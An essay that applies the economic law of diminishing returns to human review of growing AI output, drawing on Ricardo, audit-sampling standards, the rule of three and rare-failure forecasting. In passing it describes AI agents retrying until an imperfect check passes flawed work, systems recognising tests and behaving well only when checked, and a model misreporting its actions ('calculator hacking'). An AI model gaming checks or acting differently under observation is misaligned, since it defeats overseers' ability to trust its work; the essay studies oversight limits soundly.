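# Diminishing returns when AI labour grows and human review capacity stays fixed

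## Ricardo's farm and the question about AI review

Under the law of diminishing returns, one of the oldest propositions in economics, if a producer keeps adding one input, such as labour, while another, such as land, stays fixed, each addition eventually raises output by less than the one before. AI companies may now be in a similar position. AI labour, the work that AI systems do and that companies obtain with computing power, is growing very fast. Human review capacity, the hours of competent human checking available in a given period, is growing slowly, and we can start by assuming that it is fixed. Does the law then apply? If so, does each further addition of AI labour add less safety assurance, meaning justified confidence that harmful failures are absent or rare?

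### How people review AI work now

Roughly, AI agents produce work, other AI systems screen it, and people approve it. An agent is an AI system that can run programs, look at the results and carry on for hours without further instructions. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that line counts overstate the gain in productivity. They are a better guide to how much reviewers have to read. Engineers direct and review instead of typing, and an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

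Research is going the same way, more slowly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision: 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. The figure deserves some caution because Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had a separate Claude model judge how automated each kind of task was, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). At OpenAI, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run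 checks* (2026), and a single researcher can use a great deal of AI labour in a day, with the heaviest users running up daily computing bills of as much as $23,000 on coding agents.

The proportions are most extreme in monitoring. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents. One automated monitor checks actions before they happen, and it blocked about 0.002% of them. Another checks finished sessions and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week. People then review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, according to IT之家. Anthropic has also argued against requiring a person to approve every agent action, which it says would create friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

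### Turgot's spring and Ricardo's corn

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, a French administrator and economist, gave the first full statement of the law of diminishing returns in 1767, in remarks on an essay that had won a prize from the agricultural society of Limoges. The essay put the yearly return on ordinary good farming at 250 for every 100 spent. Turgot granted the figure but doubted that further spending would earn the same rate. He compared the soil to a spring loaded with a series of equal weights. The first weight may hardly move a stiff spring, but the next ones bend it visibly. Once the spring has bent far enough, a weight that would earlier have moved it an inch moves it at most a twenty-fourth of an inch.

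Farming follows the same course in the passage translated in *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (Cannan, 1892). Seed thrown on unprepared ground is mostly lost. One ploughing makes the crop larger, and a second and third may multiply it by four or by ten, so the crop grows much faster than the spending. Past a certain point, more spending adds less and less to the crop, and eventually nothing.

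Turgot had no influence on the English economists. Cannan argued that they got the law of diminishing returns from the price of wheat during the wars with France. A quarter of wheat (eight bushels) averaged 45 shillings in the 1770s and about 99 shillings in 1810 to 1814, and landowners responded by enclosing heaths and commons that nobody had thought worth ploughing. In 1815 Edward West, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo each generalised from this experience. Ricardo's version is the one that lasted, mainly through the chapter on rent in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817).

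In that chapter, Ricardo describes a tenant who spends £1,000 on good land and obtains 100 quarters of corn. A second £1,000 on the same land adds 85 quarters, and a third adds 75. Economists call this use of more capital and labour on the same land the intensive margin. A little earlier in the chapter, Ricardo gives a different series, 100, 90 and 80 quarters, for equal outlays on three lands of decreasing quality. Economists call this expansion onto worse land the extensive margin.

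A farmer chooses between the two margins by comparing their returns. On Ricardo's numbers, a farmer who has already invested once in the best land does better to open the second-best land (90) than to invest again in the best (85), and better to invest again in the best than to open the third-best (80). In order, the returns from all the options are 100, 90, 85, 80 and 75. They fall partly because the next plot is poorer and partly because more capital goes into a fixed plot, and only the second cause is the law of diminishing returns in the strict sense.

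Whoever owns the fixed input gains from this. For each dose, the tenant will pay the landlord the difference between its yield and that of the last dose, so the rent of the best land is nothing after one dose, 15 quarters after two, and 35 after three. Ricardo also worked out the effect of an improvement in farming. Suppose four doses yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters, 340 in all, and a better manure or crop rotation then raises each yield by 25. Three doses now give 345, so if the country needs only 340, the farmer can drop the fourth. Each dose still yields 10 quarters less than the one before, because the improvement adds the same amount to every dose.

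All of these figures are hypothetical. Cannan complained that the hypothetical numbers in Ricardo's 1815 pamphlet look like proofs but only illustrate the thesis, and his complaint applies equally to the later chapter.

### The law and its conditions

Output is F(L, H), where L is the variable input and H is the fixed input. The marginal product of L is the extra output from one more unit of L, which is F(L + 1, H) − F(L, H), or ∂F/∂L in calculus. The law of diminishing returns is the claim that, for any given H, the marginal product of L falls as L rises beyond some level.

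The words "some level" matter because returns can start to fall at different points. Ricardo's fall from the second dose on, while Turgot's rise for a while first. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which taught the law to generations of students, puts the turning point "sooner or later" and allows that in exceptional cases the returns to successive doses may rise and fall alternately before it. The law is therefore hard to refute but also rather weak, since it is consistent with returns that have only risen so far.

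The law of diminishing returns depends on three conditions. One input has to stay fixed, because a farmer who can rent the next field at the old price never needs to crowd the first one. Technique also has to stay the same, and Marshall assumed throughout that the arts of cultivation did not change as labour and capital were added. Finally, each added "dose" has to be alike. Marshall took the word from James Mill and used it to mean equal portions of labour and capital combined. If the tenth labourer is weaker than the first, a smaller tenth return may be due to the labourer rather than the land.

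The law of diminishing returns is easily confused with decreasing returns to scale, which concern what happens when all the inputs grow together. The usual test for decreasing returns to scale is whether the inputs' elasticities sum to less than one. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. If the sum is less than one, doubling every input less than doubles output. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), for example, the elasticities for data, computing and model size sum to less than one for most of the computer-vision systems analysed. This result neither implies the law of diminishing returns nor follows from it. If output equals the square root of L × H, for instance, doubling both inputs doubles output, so returns to scale are constant, but with H fixed, each further unit of L adds less than the last.

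A falling average is different from a falling marginal product. Suppose successive doses yield 10, 30, 50, 40 and 35. The marginal product starts to fall at the fourth dose, but the average yield per dose is still rising at the fifth, from 30 after three doses to 32.5 and then 33. Turgot slightly conflated the two, since he placed the start of diminishing returns where the crop is largest relative to the spending, which is where the average peaks. The marginal product peaks earlier, so a manager who watches averages will notice diminishing returns late.

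The law also does not imply that adding more of an input ever reduces total output. Turgot's last dose adds nothing to the crop, but it does not shrink it. When an addition lowers the total, economists call this negative returns, and claiming that it happens requires a separate argument. This distinction will matter for AI review, where some of the worries are that assurance falls as AI labour grows.

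West and Marshall both argued for the law of diminishing returns from what farmers do. Marshall pointed out that if a small plot gave the same return to the tenth dose of capital and labour as to the first, any farmer could give up nearly all his land, apply every dose to the rest and save nearly all his rent. Farmers don't do this. Similarly, if a company could keep adding AI agents under a single reviewer without any loss of return, it would need only one reviewer. Companies keep more than one, though they may have other reasons for that. The argument is reasonable, but it shows only that returns fall somewhere within the range people actually face, not where or how fast.

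The historical record is not much help. Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, found that even the economists most responsible for the law of diminishing returns had defined it loosely, given many weak and incomplete proofs, and rarely offered empirical evidence. He asked whether economists rely on the law because it is fundamental or because it is convenient. Cannan objected more pointedly that West, Malthus and Ricardo had generalised from a few years of war to claim that farming becomes less productive as nations grow richer, in spite of all improvements. That claim was false, since an ever smaller share of the population had been feeding the rest. In Cannan's view, later writers kept either the statement that returns would diminish but for the causes that make them increase, or Turgot's statement that there is always a point beyond which returns diminish.

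Only Turgot's statement is useful for AI review. It assumes that technique stays fixed, so it can't forecast the returns to AI work, where technique changes within months. Applying it to review also needs a separate argument, because diminishing returns from soil are no reason to expect them from code reviewers.

### How far one input can stand in for another

Even if the law of diminishing returns holds for review, it leaves open the main question of how sharply returns fall. Marshall compared soil to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because fertility depends on the element in shortest supply and adding more of the others does little good. Some inputs work this way, but others can replace each other fairly well, as a good tractor can replace several farmhands.

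Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Imagine a producer who keeps costs as low as possible, and let one input become 1% dearer relative to the other. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the producer then shifts the mix towards the cheaper one. A standard formula that keeps this number constant is

Y = (0.5 L^r + 0.5 H^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Fix H at 1 and let L grow.

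| L | Output at σ = 0.25 | Marginal product | Output at σ = 2 | Marginal product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.07 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.005 | 2.25 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.0001 | 4.33 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1.26 | almost 0 | 30.25 | 0.28 |
| without limit | never above 1.26 | towards 0 | without limit | towards 0.25 |

The law holds in both halves of the table, since each marginal product is smaller than the one above it. But on the left, the second unit of L brings most of the gain in output that adding L can ever bring, while on the right, a hundredfold increase in L raises output thirtyfold. Output on the left has a ceiling because σ = 0.25 makes the exponent r equal to −3, so the term in L shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches 0.5 to the power −1/3, or 1.26. The only way to raise this ceiling is to add more of the scarce input,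 H. With two units of H, the ceiling is 2.52.

The scarce input caps total output only when σ is below 1. At σ = 1, output in this example is the square root of L, which has no ceiling, although the marginal product of L falls towards zero. So someone who says that AI labour faces diminishing returns because reviewers are scarce could mean that spending more on AI labour is nearly useless, or that it is somewhat less good value than it was. The law of diminishing returns covers both cases, though they call for very different decisions.

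### AI research with a fixed stock of chips

Measurements from software work come closer to review, but the fullest argument over this number concerns AI research. AI research needs thinking, to come up with ideas and design experiments, and chips to run the experiments on. AI systems may soon do most of the thinking, but the stock of chips cannot grow as fast because it depends on factories and power stations. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this case by holding computing power for experiments constant while cognitive labour grows in step with the quality of the software. The chips correspond to the land on Ricardo's farm. People care about this case because it bears on whether AI systems could speed up their own development in a runaway fashion.

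If labour and experiments are complements, any acceleration lasts only until the chips run short. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, made this argument for a bottleneck in a passage that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes, and added that it knew of no good estimate of how strong the complementarity is. However, more thinking can replace some experiments, because a larger research staff can choose its tests more carefully, design them better and run them at small scale first.

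Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply the missing estimate. They used 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power used in training. If firms keep costs down, the amount of research computing per employee should respond to the price of employees relative to chips, and the strength of that response is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and firms used far more of it per person. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58. Chips and labour therefore look like good substitutes, which would put AI research on the right-hand side of the table above.

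Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, meaning research computing divided by the computing that a frontier training run takes. They did this because finding out whether an idea works on the largest models may require testing it on models close to that size, and the largest models keep growing. If training runs grow tenfold, the same chips allow a tenth as many such experiments. Measured this way, the fixed input had become more expensive relative to wages instead of cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

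Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations on parts of the data and with other methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw computing power | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Chip prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

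They describe the results as qualitatively similar. That is fair for the right-hand column, but in the middle column, calculating chip prices differently moves the estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. The lower estimate, 0.89, has a standard error of 0.10, so it can't be distinguished from 1 and doesn't show that the inputs are complements. The change still matters because 1 is the border between a ceiling and no ceiling.

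The data also have a serious weakness, which the two economists acknowledge. They had no figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every firm in every year. If the ratio is wrong but constant, the error matters little, because the regression's constant term absorbs it. But a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates, and the second one badly, because the assumption implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

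In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one to three, although the definitions may differ. They would like a laboratory to run an experiment that gives its teams randomised amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

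Chan and colleagues judge the evidence to be mixed, and they also trace the disagreement to whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small models and may get better at it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a reason for pessimism. Much of the measured progress in software may come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scale, and these are hard to find with small tests. The newest model, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves the shortage of computing power for experiments to later research.

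That last model is useful for thinking about review. It treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution between 0 and 1, and only humans can do some of them. The share of human-only tasks shrinks as the technology improves, so human labour need not cap the total. A low elasticity is a reason to expect a ceiling only while the scarce input remains necessary for the same tasks.

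Cunningham and colleagues identify human labour as another possible bottleneck, besides chips. If agents can help with only some parts of research, then computing power spent on running more agents loses value as it outgrows the human staff. The researchers also expect AI to speed up research most where checking a result takes few resources, as when making a program run faster, and less where it takes many, as when designing a new model.

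### Reviewers, AI labour and assurance

In the case of AI review, reviewers' hours (H) take the place of land, AI labour (L) takes the place of farm labour, and safety assurance takes the place of corn. The analogy fits better than Ricardo's farm in one respect, because copies of one model are more alike than any two farmhands, so the doses of labour really are equal. It fits worse in three others. New models keep arriving, so technique does not stay constant. Firms can hire and train reviewers, so it is open to dispute whether H stays fixed. Safety assurance also can't be measured the way corn can.

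Human review capacity may stay constant in hours but fall in complete reviews if each piece of AI work becomes longer or harder to follow, just as a fixed stock of chips yields fewer frontier experiments when training runs grow. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same firms by switching between two such measures of compute. An elasticity for human review could also depend on the measure, so anyone who quotes one should say whether it treats hours or complete reviews as the scarce input.

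Ricardo's two margins also apply to AI review. A company that adds AI labour but keeps the same expert reviewers is working on the intensive margin. If it gives some of the reviewing to people with less expertise, it has moved to the extensive margin, like a farmer who starts cultivating worse land. Ricardo's account of rent applies too, since an expert reviewer's hour should become more valuable as AI labour grows.

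Ricardo's tenant can only put his capital into the soil, but a company can use AI labour in at least three ways. The law of diminishing returns applies to them differently.

An organisation can have AI systems produce more work for people to review, such as more code and more experiments. This adds to what the reviewers have to cover without helping them cover it. If their hours stay the same, a smaller share of the work gets a full review, and more failures may slip into use. The returns to the extra AI labour would then be negative, not just diminishing.

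AI systems can also make many attempts at passing a check, whether the check is a human reviewer's approval or an automated test. If the check is imperfect, some of the work that passes will be wrong, and an agent that can try a thousand times has many chances to produce such work. Ricardo's farm has no equivalent problem, because growing wheat doesn't depend on a check that could accept an imitation.

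The company can also have AI systems help with the review itself, as Anthropic does when Claude reads proposed changes or a monitor picks out transcripts for people to look at. This use most resembles a dose of capital on Ricardo's land, though how closely depends on what the AI system does. If it prepares files for an expert who still has to read them all, it is like another £1,000 spent on the same plot. If it makes the expert better or faster at all the work, it is more like the new manure, which raises the return on every dose. If it takes over part of the expert's job, it is like bringing new land into cultivation, and the company will have to find out how good that land is.

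## What counts as safety assurance

Safety assurance has no unit comparable to the quarters of corn that Ricardo's tenant farmer could count. Anyone who claims that more AI labour has raised or lowered it therefore has to choose a measure first. There are at least four possible measures, and a single change in how a company reviews its AI work can improve one while making another worse.

### Four measures

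Suppose AI systems produce N outputs in a month, a fraction p of them contain a harmful failure, and reviewers check n of the outputs to the required depth. The checked share is n/N. Companies can count it easily, but it measures only effort, because a reviewer who reads every output and approves them all, including those with harmful failures, still has a checked share of 100%.

The detection rate, d, is the probability that a review finds a failure when one exists. It is much harder to measure, because review records list the failures that reviewers found, not the ones they missed. A company can estimate it by planting known failures or by having better reviewers repeat some of the reviews.

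The upper bound on the failure rate is the highest plausible p, usually at 95% confidence, after reviewers examine a random sample. Undetected failures are the expected number of failures that pass into use in the period. If reviewers pick outputs at random and the company fixes every failure they find, that number is N × p × (1 − d × n/N), which is all the failures minus those the reviewers catch.

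The table starts from 10,000 outputs, 10 of which contain a failure. Reviewers check 1,000 outputs at random and have an 80% chance of detecting a failure in an output that contains one. The bound is what the company could state if the reviewers found no failures.

| Case | Checked share | Detection rate | Upper bound if all reviews are clean | Undetected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 0.37% | 9.2 |
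| Twice as many reviews, each shallower | 20% | 30% | 0.50% | 9.4 |
| Same reviews, aimed at the riskiest outputs | 10% | 80% | none | 6.0 |
| A better AI system, with half the failures | 10% | 80% | 0.37% | 4.6 |

In the second row, the company has lowered the review depth it requires so that reviewers can check twice as much work. A manager who reports the share of work checked would call this an improvement, although all the other measures are worse.

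In the third row, reviewers spend their time on a tenth of the outputs, which contains half the failures. Undetected failures fall by about a third, but the reviews no longer support any bound on the overall failure rate, because the outputs are not a random sample. Reading the 50 or so highest-priority transcripts each week, as Anthropic's reviewers do, is a sensible way to find failures, but it has the same limitation.

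### What auditors promise

Auditors of company accounts also have to vouch for far more items than they can examine. *AS 1000*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for auditors of American listed companies, sets the goal of reasonable assurance, which is "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 200*, an auditor has reasonable assurance once audit risk is acceptably low. Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors therefore vouch for the accounts as a whole, with some tolerance for small errors, rather than for each entry.

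PCAOB's *AS 1101* breaks audit risk into three parts. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement before anyone applies a control. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. The auditor can only assess the first two, since they are the company's risks. If they are high, the auditor must lower detection risk by gathering more evidence.

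An appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, puts this into a formula:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk and CR is control risk. The last two terms split detection risk between analytical procedures (AP), such as comparing totals with what the auditor would expect, and tests of individual items (TD). An auditor might accept an audit risk of 5% and set inherent risk at its maximum of 1. If the company's controls would miss half of the misstatements, and the analytical procedures would miss 30% of those, the auditor can accept a risk of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%, that the tests of individual items miss a remaining misstatement. An auditor who can't rely on the controls or the analytical procedures has to get that risk down to 5%.

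The audit risk model applies fairly naturally to AI review. Inherent risk becomes the chance that an AI system's raw work contains a serious failure, control risk the chance that automated tests and monitors let it through, and detection risk the chance that human reviewers miss it. On this view, a company could need less from its reviewers as its AI systems improve. But multiplying the three risks is valid only if each layer's chance of a miss is calculated for failures that the earlier layers missed. If a monitor and a reviewer overlook the same failures, multiplying their separate miss rates makes the pair look safer than it is. PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid that leaves out some factors, and IFAC treats risk assessment as professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

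The formula assumes a detection rate close to 100%, and a company whose reviewers read long, unfamiliar code written by an AI system has no basis for that assumption. PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, the risk that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than examining everything would, from nonsampling risk, which remains even if the auditor examines everything. An auditor may use the wrong procedure (asking customers to confirm recorded debts won't reveal unrecorded ones) or may fail to recognise a misstatement in the items examined. The formula's high detection rate comes from the appendix's assumption that good quality control has made nonsampling risk negligible.

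### The rule of three

In an example from AS 2315, an auditor will tolerate a deviation rate of 5%, meaning that staff may have skipped a prescribed control on up to 5% of items. If the auditor examines 60 items and finds no deviations, they can conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low.

The arithmetic behind the example is short. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent random items are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

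(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 60 clean items the bound is 3/60, or 5%, as in the auditors' example. With 1,000 it is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons because having no complications so far does not mean the risk is zero. Some surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

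The derivation does not use N, the number of outputs, because the chance that a random draw turns up a failure depends only on the proportion of failures. So 1,000 clean reviews bound the failure rate near 0.3% whether the company has 10,000 outputs or 10 million. With 10,000 outputs the exact bound is slightly tighter, 0.28%, because the reviewers have seen a tenth of them. Auditors use the same principle. Under AS 2315, the number of items has virtually no effect on the sample size unless the population is very small, and IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish version of the international standard on sampling, calls the effect negligible.

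IAASA allows one exception, for monetary unit sampling, in which auditors treat each euro in the accounts as an item and set their tolerance as an amount of money. When the total value of the accounts grows, the sample has to grow too, unless the tolerable amount rises in proportion. The same is true of any tolerance set as an absolute number rather than a rate. If a company has N AI outputs and will accept at most K failures in total, the number of clean reviews, n, must be large enough that 3/n is no more than K/N. This means n must be at least 3N/K. To stay within 30 failures, the company needs 1,000 clean reviews for 10,000 outputs and a million for 10 million.

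The simple bound also assumes that reviewers catch every failure they look at. If they catch only a fraction d, a clean review is weaker evidence and the bound rises to 3/(n × d), the formula used in the table. For 1,000 clean reviews, the bound is 0.37% at 80% detection and 3% at 10% detection.

Finally, the bound is a worst plausible case, not an estimate. Multiplying 0.3% by 10 million outputs gives 30,000 failures, but there is no reason to expect that many from a good AI system. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate instead. This is good advice where such information exists, but for a new AI system it may come largely from the developer and from older systems that behaved differently.

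### Failures too rare to sample

Showing that a failure rate is at most one in a million takes 3 million reviews that find no failures. At ten minutes each, that is half a million hours, or 250 people working for a year. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that it may take many thousands of runs to see a failure that affects one input in 10,000 even once, and many more to estimate its rate.

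Using AI labour to produce and grade samples makes rarer failures detectable, but the rarest can still be missed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations from earlier OpenAI models, had a new model write the next reply, and used automated graders to count misbehaviour. They set the smallest rate they expected to detect at about 0.003%, the same figure the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no misbehaviour. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is a little under 10%.

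Testers have better methods than waiting for a failure to turn up. They can sample more heavily where they expect trouble and then correct for the uneven sampling. They can also measure how likely each query is to cause a failure, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Many queries that usually draw a harmless reply have a small chance of drawing a harmful one, and this probability carries more information than a single pass or fail. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest probabilities in a small test set, fitted a line to how the extremes grow with the number of queries, and extended the line to larger numbers. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is a wide margin, and extrapolation works only for behaviour that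 someone has thought to define and measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites seven papers from 2026 on related methods, so the field is moving quickly.

### Failures that cluster

Suppose an AI agent handles most work perfectly but always fails at database migrations, which make up 0.2% of its tasks. A random sample of 1,000 reviews has about a one in seven chance of including no migrations. The company would then correctly announce a failure rate below 0.3%, but every customer who asked for a migration would get a broken database, because the bound applies only to the average over all tasks. Auditing rules address this problem by requiring auditors who divide accounts into groups to project the results from each group only to that group.

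Clustering weakens the evidence more when reviewers draw their sample in clumps. If 1,000 outputs come from 20 sessions, and outputs in the same session tend to succeed or fail together, the reviewers have closer to 20 independent observations than 1,000. In the extreme case, where all outputs in a session share the same result, the bound is 14% instead of 0.3%. IAASA warns against selecting blocks of neighbouring items because items in a sequence usually resemble each other.

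Clusters can also help reviewers. When auditors notice that several misstatements share a feature, such as a location or a type of transaction, they may examine every item with that feature. Similarly, a reviewer who finds one broken migration can use it to find all the others, which is much harder when failures have nothing in common.

### Outputs that look clean

Random sampling protects against bad luck in the choice of items but not against concealment. IFAC acknowledges that carefully planned fraud, such as collusion to falsify documents, may make audit procedures ineffective, and that more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. Similarly, in the corrected rule of three, d is zero for any kind of failure that reviewers have no chance of recognising, so no number of clean reviews puts a bound on its rate. Even an AI agent that isn't scheming will tend to deliver work whose remaining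 faults are hard to see if it keeps revising that work until a reviewer or a test accepts it.

Choosing items at random after the work is finished helps against a system that behaves well only when it expects a check. Tests before release don't have this protection if the AI system can recognise them. Williams and colleagues used a detector built on GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. A system may recognise a test without exploiting that knowledge, but a clean record on recognisable tests is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. The detector's results for replies in the simulated deployments were much closer to its results for real use, which is probably the strongest argument for simulating deployments.

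Auditors also interpret a single finding differently depending on intent. Under AS 2315, an irregularity ordinarily calls for a broader investigation than an honest error, because whoever arranged one may have arranged others. Likewise, one deliberate deception by an AI agent should worry a reviewer more than one bug, even though each counts as one failure.

### Systems that change

The rule of three treats every output as a draw from the same source. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) show why this assumption matters in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method bounds the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure testers have never seen. It works because this chance can only fall as testers discover more kinds of failure, as long as the system and its tasks stay the same. If the failure rate could change arbitrarily between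 draws, they write, the problem would be "hopeless", because past draws would carry no information about future ones.

Even a stable system can require many labels. On records of real coding sessions, with 538 categories of failure, Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 correctly labelled sessions to get the bound below 10%. Under the rule of three, 29 clean items would give the same figure, but these sessions contained failures, and new kinds kept appearing. Using a cheap automated labeller, with correct labels for a random sample of its work, cut the number of correct labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. AI labour can therefore replace some careful labelling, provided every real failure has some chance of getting a correct label. Otherwise, the labeller could miss a whole class of failures without anyone noticing.

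In practice, AI systems change constantly. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may partly explain this. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, so a larger sample would not have fixed it.

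Auditors partly account for changes over time by sampling from the whole period under audit instead of a convenient month. For AI, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes the stricter rule that each piece of evidence should name the exact configuration tested, including the model's tools and permissions, and carry an expiry date. Changing part of the system would invalidate the evidence that depends on that part. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, but the reasoning seems sound, because even many clean reviews of last month's model are evidence about this month's only to the extent that the two are alike.

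### Harms that add up and harms that need only one miss

Some harms add up. If each wrong refund costs £20, a company only needs to know its expected loss, which is the expected number of undetected failures multiplied by £20. Other harms, such as an agent leaking the weights of a dangerous model, are so large that the relevant measure is the probability of at least one failure. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and for N outputs that each fail with probability p it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

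At a failure rate of one in a million, 10,000 outputs carry a 1% chance of at least one failure. With 10 million outputs, the expected number of failures is ten, and at least one is almost certain. The probability of at least one failure nearly equals the expected number while both are small, but is noticeably lower once the expected number approaches one.

Random sampling helps little against the second kind of harm. To keep the chance of any failure among 10,000 outputs below 1%, the company needs a failure rate of about one in a million. It would need 3 million clean reviews to establish that rate by random sampling, which is 300 times the number of outputs. Reviewing every output would work better, but the remaining risk would depend on the detection rate. If one output in 10,000 fails on average, reviewers who detect 80% of failures leave an 18% chance that at least one gets through,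 and they would need to detect 99% to reduce that chance to 1%.

Under AS 2315, auditors should likewise examine individually any item for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, such as one that could by itself contain a misstatement as large as the whole tolerable amount. They sample from the rest. An AI company could do the same if it can tell in advance which outputs could cause a catastrophe. This may be feasible for code that touches access controls. It is less clear for a research agent whose one dangerous action might occur in any of a thousand routine steps.

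### Confidence in a system and confidence in an output

A company deciding whether to release a model needs evidence about the whole system, while an engineer deciding whether to merge a code change needs evidence about that change. Evidence for one decision is often poor evidence for the other. For example, a single clean output, however carefully reviewed, gives an upper bound of 95% on the system's failure rate, which is practically no bound.

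A system's record gives a starting estimate of the risk in a particular output. If the failure rate is 0.3%, an unreviewed output has a 0.3% chance of containing a failure, and one that has passed a review that catches 80% of failures has a chance of about 0.06%. Both figures assume that the output is typical. If the task is known to be a database migration, the system's record on migrations is a better guide than its overall average.

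A mechanical check is a test or proof checker whose result needs no human judgement on each item. Such a check can completely separate confidence in a piece of work from confidence in the AI system that produced it. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct however often the AI system that wrote it makes mistakes, though a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted.

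## More AI output and the same reviewers

When AI systems produce more work and the same people have to review it, a short argument suggests that safety assurance must fall:

1. AI output grows.
2. Each output takes some human time to review.
3. The human time available for review is fixed.
4. An output is more likely to fail in use if nobody reviews it.
5. Therefore, safety assurance falls as AI output grows.

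Few people dispute that output is growing, at Anthropic and elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports that AI also writes at least 75% of new code at OpenAI and Google. At Meta, the number of code changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the average change doubled in length, so each developer now submits roughly three times as much code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes to AI agents. Over the same year, the share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours fell.

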